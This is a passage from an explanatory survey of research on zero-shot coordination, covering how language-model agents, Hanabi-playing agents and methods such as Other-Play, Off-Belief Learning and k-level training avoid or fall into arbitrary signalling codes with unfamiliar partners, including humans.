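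*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies language models using a game very similar to the button example. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or off without penalty, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which lowers the pair's reward by 5. A correct guess adds 10 to their reward and a wrong one subtracts 10. Either player can also quit for a small reward. Removing the wall guarantees a reward of 5, so if Bob always guesses, the light is the better choice only when Alice is more than 75% sure that he shares her code.

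The models' instructions were to aim for high scores with independent partners, yet most pairs scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code but chose "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for the dog "the natural convention". Several other models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the light carried no information about the animal.

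The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and the rest of the time it turned the light on for both animals. Newer models don't consistently do better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues also had models write a single program for both players, which resembles joint planning. Across nine games, the two halves of a program did considerably better with each other than with programs written separately. Many of the programs used alphabetical order to choose a code. Some matched "cat" with "on" because they put both words first, while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, and so matched "cat" with "off". This order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund*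 (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Shared habits sometimes worked very well. In a small card game with two equally good codes, the programs independently matched A with 1 and C with 2 and got nearly perfect scores. Standard methods for coordinating with strangers choose a safer option that scores lower. But in another version, where the best strategy matched A with 2 and C with 1, the programs did worse together because some used that strategy while others still matched the letters and numbers in order.

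The models had less trouble with meanings they could derive. In a hinting game that rewards inferences much like the one about "pale", models that chose one action at a time did as well as people and used the same strategies, though they occasionally failed in ways people probably wouldn't. The models that wrote programs did poorly because they relied on sorting or position instead.

People also use arbitrary codes if somebody teaches them. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and depend on hints about color and rank. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, compared how often each play failed with how often it would be expected to fail if the player used only the literal content of the hints. They studied people from an online community that teaches its own conventions, and five levels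 of artificial agents. The first level learned to take hints literally, and each later level learned to interpret the play of the level before it.

Both groups had learned to treat a color hint as a signal to play the card. When level-5 agents played a card immediately after such a hint, the hint's literal meaning implied a 41% risk of failure, but only 0.8% of these plays failed. People also failed less often than the literal meaning predicted, by almost the same margin. Because the agents' reasoning started from literal play, the signal seems to be one that both sides can derive. The habit was also hard to remove. When the researchers stopped the agents from playing these cards immediately, the agents mostly played them later, and their average score fell only from 24.1 to 22.1.

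People also used a convention that no level of agent had really learned. A player hints at one card to ask their partner to play another, and the convention fixes that other card's position in the partner's hand. In the clearest cases, these plays had a 70% chance of failing going by the literal meaning of the hints, but people failed only 6% of the time. Level-5 agents rarely made such plays, even though they scored higher than the average human pair. The researchers found that depth of reasoning alone didn't explain the difference.

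*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) is more optimistic than Hayler and colleagues about programs written by language models. But in one of its Hanabi tests, the agents receive the written conventions that human players use, so they don't have to guess which code their partner follows. They still have to turn those conventions into a working strategy.

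## How can arbitrary codes be prevented?

Written conventions help only if both sides have read them, and a person who meets a robot for the first time probably hasn't. Learning theorists have tried to forbid codes that depend on prior agreement. AI researchers have trained agents so that they gain nothing from such codes, or have adapted the agents to codes people already use.

### A rule against collusion

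In theories of teaching, an easy way for a teacher and learner to cheat is to number the concepts and objects in advance. If there are at least as many objects as concepts, the teacher can convey the fifth concept by showing the fifth object, whatever the concept is. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, describe this trick and the usual rule against it, which Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. Under this rule, the teacher must label every example truthfully, and if her examples lead the learner to the right concept, the learner must keep that concept when it sees further examples that fit it.

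Suppose exactly one of five objects belongs to the concept. Two colluders could agree that "object 2 doesn't belong" means object 1 does, and that "object 4 doesn't belong" means object 3 does. If the learner sees both examples, they fit "object 1" and "object 3" equally well, so the rule would require the learner to infer both, which is impossible. But the rule permits the shortcut from recursive teaching, where the learner infers from one negative example that no object belongs. Further negative examples don't change that conclusion, and a positive example would not fit it.

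Kirkpatrick and colleagues turned the rule into a simple test. Two concepts clash if the teacher's examples for each also fit the other, and a learner can obey the rule if and only if no two concepts clash. The learner looks for a concept that fits everything it has seen and whose own teaching examples are all included. Without clashes, it never finds more than one. No other model that obeys the rule needs fewer examples in the worst case, but the smallest set of examples can be hard to find. Deciding whether one positive example per concept is enough is NP-hard, whereas the same question takes linear time for recursive teaching. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026) still lists as open whether the number of examples can exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many random examples a learner needs.

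A perfect code that cooperative inference reaches from a square table always passes this test. If two of its hypotheses clashed, we could swap their data and get a second positive diagonal, so CI would be below 1. But some codes that pass are still arbitrary. In an example from Kirkpatrick and colleagues, the concepts are the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}. The teacher can convey each pair by showing its first number or by showing its second. Both codes pass, but a learner who expects one will always misunderstand a teacher who uses the other. Cooperative inference would mix the two and succeed half the time.

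The rule also treats fit as all or nothing. "Pale" and "blue" each fit both the pale blue tile and the pale gray one to some degree, so the rule would forbid the useful inference that "pale" means the gray tile.

### Relabeling the partner's world

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) starts with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they pick the same lever from the first nine, or 0.9 if they both pick the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so strangers who aim for them match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would do much better by picking the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both identify.

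Other-Play finds this lever by changing the training objective. A symmetry of a game is a way of relabeling its states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. Other-Play chooses the strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximize

[average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ]

where J is the shared payoff and φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy after relabeling. A code that depends on particular labels fails under most relabelings, so it earns little in training.

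In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways to permute the five colors. Agents trained without Other-Play scored 23.97 out of 25 with copies of themselves but only 2.52 with separately trained partners. Other-Play raised the score with separately trained partners to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a standard agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the standard agent.

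Other-Play removes only codes that break the symmetries it is given. One Hanabi agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colors leaves this code unchanged, so Other-Play doesn't remove it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) addresses part of this problem by learning a wider class of transformations, including equivalences that go beyond relabeling.

### Interpreting the past by a fixed policy

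Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, describe another way to break the loop between strategy and interpretation in the model of Fisac and colleagues. Each agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if a fixed base policy, π₀, had chosen the actions. It then plans ahead on the assumption that everyone will follow the new policy, π₁:

π₁(a | history) is proportional to exp(Q(a) / T)

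Q(a) is the expected payoff of action a, given the beliefs that π₀ implies about the past and given that everyone follows π₁ from then on. T is a small positive number that makes the agent split ties evenly. At the last turn, Q depends only on π₀, so only one set of choice probabilities is possible. Those probabilities determine Q at the turn before, and so on back to the first turn. Separately trained agents should therefore arrive at the same policy, which can then serve as the base policy for the next level.

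If π₀ is random, past actions carry only the information that the world itself reveals. A hint that a card is green still shows that it is green, but it doesn't suggest that the partner wants it played. The agents can also give up some reward to reveal a fact. In the cat-and-dog game described earlier, which comes from this paper, the level-1 agents removed the wall and earned 5 with every partner. Agents trained by ordinary self-play used the light instead. When Hu and colleagues paired them with separately trained partners, they won 10 about half the time and lost 10 the rest.

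The method needs the players to take turns. If they choose simultaneously, as with the levers, the designer must put their choices in some order, and the order can affect the result.

K-level training also starts from a random policy but follows the level-k model, so a level-1 agent expects its partner to keep acting randomly. In the cognitive-hierarchy version, level-1 agents in the cat-and-dog game quit, because a random partner wouldn't use any information it received. Higher-level agents went straight to arbitrary codes for the light.

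Applied to the path example, both methods rebuild the sequence of literal and pedagogic agents. A random human walks on the grass whether or not it is allowed, so the level-1 robot learns nothing from her. The level-1 human expects no useful response from the robot and just takes a good route, which makes her the literal human, H0. If ties are split evenly, the levels continue like this:

| Level | Off-Belief Learning | K-level training |
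|---|---|---|
| 1 | H0 and a robot that learns nothing | H0 and a robot that learns nothing |
| 2 | H1 and R0 | H0 and R0 |
| 3 | H2 and R1 | H1 and R0 |
| 4 | H3 and R2 | H1 and R1 |

The payoffs determine how a literal human behaves, so the designer doesn't have to specify it. But as in cooperative inference, the result depends on the starting point, and the designer has to decide how many levels to train. Stopping at level 1 would discard even obvious evidence, such as a person walking on the grass, which suggests that they are probably allowed to.

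### Training the levels together

The 2020 study of Other-Play also tried k-level training in Hanabi, but its separately trained agents never averaged more than 2.5 points when paired. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got much better results with k-level training by training all the levels at the same time.

When Cui and colleagues trained the levels one after another, each agent learned the quirks of the finished agent below it. The level-5 agent scored 22.77 with its own level-4 partner but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. When they trained all the levels at the same time, the scores were 23.47 and 23.16. They explain that in simultaneous training the partner keeps changing and is often partly random, so the agent can't rely on an accidental signal. They then added an agent that learns a best response to all the levels,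 with most weight on the highest two.

The next table shows average Hanabi scores for these methods. The clone is a network trained to copy people's moves on the website Board Game Arena.

| Method | Copy of itself | Separately trained partner | Clone of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
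| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| The same, plus a best response | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

Cui and colleagues describe their score of 16.59 with the clone as a new record. They list Off-Belief Learning at 16.00, but the Off-Belief Learning paper reports 16.76, so the two methods are effectively tied on this measure.

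Adding levels does not always help. Paired with an agent that mostly hints at ranks, Off-Belief Learning scored 15.99 at level 2 and 14.46 at level 4. In three-player games with the clone, it also did best at level 2.

### Staying close to human behavior

All of these methods try to avoid arbitrary codes without looking at what people do. A designer with enough records of human play can instead train an agent to copy people, then improve it while penalizing departures from the copy. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, did this with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games from the website hanab.live. Their agents minimize

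(1 − w) × [ordinary training loss] + w × D(copy‖agent)

where D is the relative entropy between the copy's choice probabilities and the agent's, and w sets how strongly the agent must resemble the copy.

The penalty lets the agent correct mistakes without abandoning human conventions. Pure copies often fail in situations that the records don't cover. In one test with three players, the copies lost all their lives in 71% of games, compared with 0.27% for the improved agents. The improved two-player agents scored 3 to 4 points more than the copies but were 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate at predicting people's moves.

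Dizdarević and colleagues built these agents as stand-ins for people, so that other researchers could test methods on them. With the two-player stand-ins, Off-Belief Learning scored 21.04 and Other-Play 13.91. A best response to a copy of human play scored 19.41 when the copy learned from only the 1,858 public two-player games, and 22.59 when it learned from the full set. A method that uses human data can therefore beat one that uses none, but here it needed far more than a couple of thousand games. It also had an advantage because the stand-ins had learned from the same games.

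Those games came from a community that teaches its own conventions, so an agent that fits them may still confuse a casual player. Dizdarević and colleagues leave testing the stand-ins with live players to future work.

Tests with the stand-ins also show that a training method can lead separately trained agents to the same code without that code suiting human play. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reports that a variant of self-play scored 24.43 with separately trained partners but only 11.64 with a bot from this challenge. Off-Belief Learning scored 23.76 with separately trained partners and 19.70 with the bot.

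Giving agents the written conventions had mixed results. When Claude Sonnet 5 received them, its programs' score when paired with a different bot rose from 6.02 to 12.79. Programs by GPT-5.6 Luna got worse, and their score fell from 13.82 to 1.54 even when paired with copies of themselves.

### Results with people

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies with live players. In it, 241 people each played Hanabi with two of eight agents. The Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. The Other-Play agent got low ratings, although it had done better with unfamiliar AI partners than any other agent in the study.

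The score that a person and an agent achieved together was only weakly related to the rating (a correlation of 0.20, excluding the agent that played randomly). People reacted strongly to moves that looked irrational. In 43% of the cases where they flagged an agent's play as questionable, the agent had played a card that it should have known was unplayable. An agent may therefore need to avoid moves that look like mistakes, even if they would make sense under its own code.

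*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) made the same comparison as Fukushima and Puphal, between actual failures and the risk of failure judged from the hints' literal content alone. In games between people, this literal risk averaged 31.4%, but only 5.3% of plays failed. Level-1 Off-Belief agents played safer cards, with a literal risk of 7.8%, and failed 6.3% of the time. At level 5, the literal risk rose to 24.1% while the failure rate fell to 2.4%. The higher-level agents recovered much of the implied meaning that level-1 agents ignore.

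They also analyzed older games between 228 people and three AI partners. Going only by the literal meaning of the hints, the cards people chose to play had a similar chance of failing with each partner, 38% to 41%. But 34.4% of the plays failed with the partner that didn't reason about intentions when choosing hints, compared with 14.4% and 17.6% with the two that did. This gap doesn't prove that the players shared a convention, because a partner that simply tends to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap. In either case, a robot that took every hint literally would miss useful information.

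### The eight meals again

In the eight-meals example, removing the arbitrary code doesn't help strangers by itself, because the robot still has to guess the meal. So suppose the human can also show the robot her written order, at a cost equal to a fifth of the value of the right meal. The average payoffs are then:

| Method | With a copy of itself | With a stranger trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
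| Joint planning | 1 | 0.13 |
| Goldman and Mathias rule | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Other-Play, if all meals are interchangeable | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Other-Play, if only left and right are | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| Off-Belief Learning from a random policy | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A joint planner never has the human show her order, because it can use its own code without penalty. The Goldman and Mathias rule forbids that code because every route fits every meal. Other-Play removes it if the designer specifies that the meals are interchangeable. If the designer specifies only that left and right are interchangeable, the human can still signal by whether each step repeats the one before. She uses four such signals for four of the meals and shows her order for the rest. A stranger misreads most of those signals.

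Off-Belief Learning ignores the route at level 1, so the human has no reason to prefer any route, and the next level has no preference to build on. In practice, small training errors can break such ties. Hu and colleagues report that their higher-level agents began to differ between runs in the cat-and-dog game, although in theory they should be identical.

K-level training can also allow an arbitrary code to return. A robot that trains with a random human loses nothing by matching each route with a particular meal. If it does so consistently, the human at the next level can learn to exploit the pattern.

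A penalty for departing from human behavior weakens the code but doesn't remove it. Suppose people's routes have nothing to do with their meals, and a person can't show her order. If the right meal earns a reward of 1 and the planner subtracts the relative entropy between her planned and observed behavior, the best plan has her take the route the code assigns to her meal with probability 0.28, up from the observed 1/8. If the robot instead learns a best response to a fixed model of people, nothing in the training rewards such a code.

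The methods that earn 0.8 with strangers would have her give up some reward to show her order at every meal, even after years with the same robot. If she already has a code, the robot could learn it. Suppose she always uses the same route for the same meal, picks meals at random, and tells the robot afterwards what she wanted. If the robot remembers each pairing and guesses among the remaining meals when it sees a new route, it gets the ninth meal right with probability 0.78 and the twenty-first with probability 0.99. The code is still arbitrary, but from the tenth meal on they both know it, and using it is worth more to her than showing the order.

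This works only if she keeps the same code while the robot learns. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) includes a test of the opposite case, in which a simulated partner switches to a different policy halfway through an episode.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested an agent that predicts its partner's intentions. Each participant worked with this agent and two others. Teams with the predicting agent earned 476 points on average, compared with 356 and 370 for teams with the other agents. Participants also rated its coordination higher, at 5.0 out of 7 against 3.7 and 3.3. These results are encouraging for agents that pay attention to their partners, but predicting what someone intends to do next is easier than working out what her signals mean.
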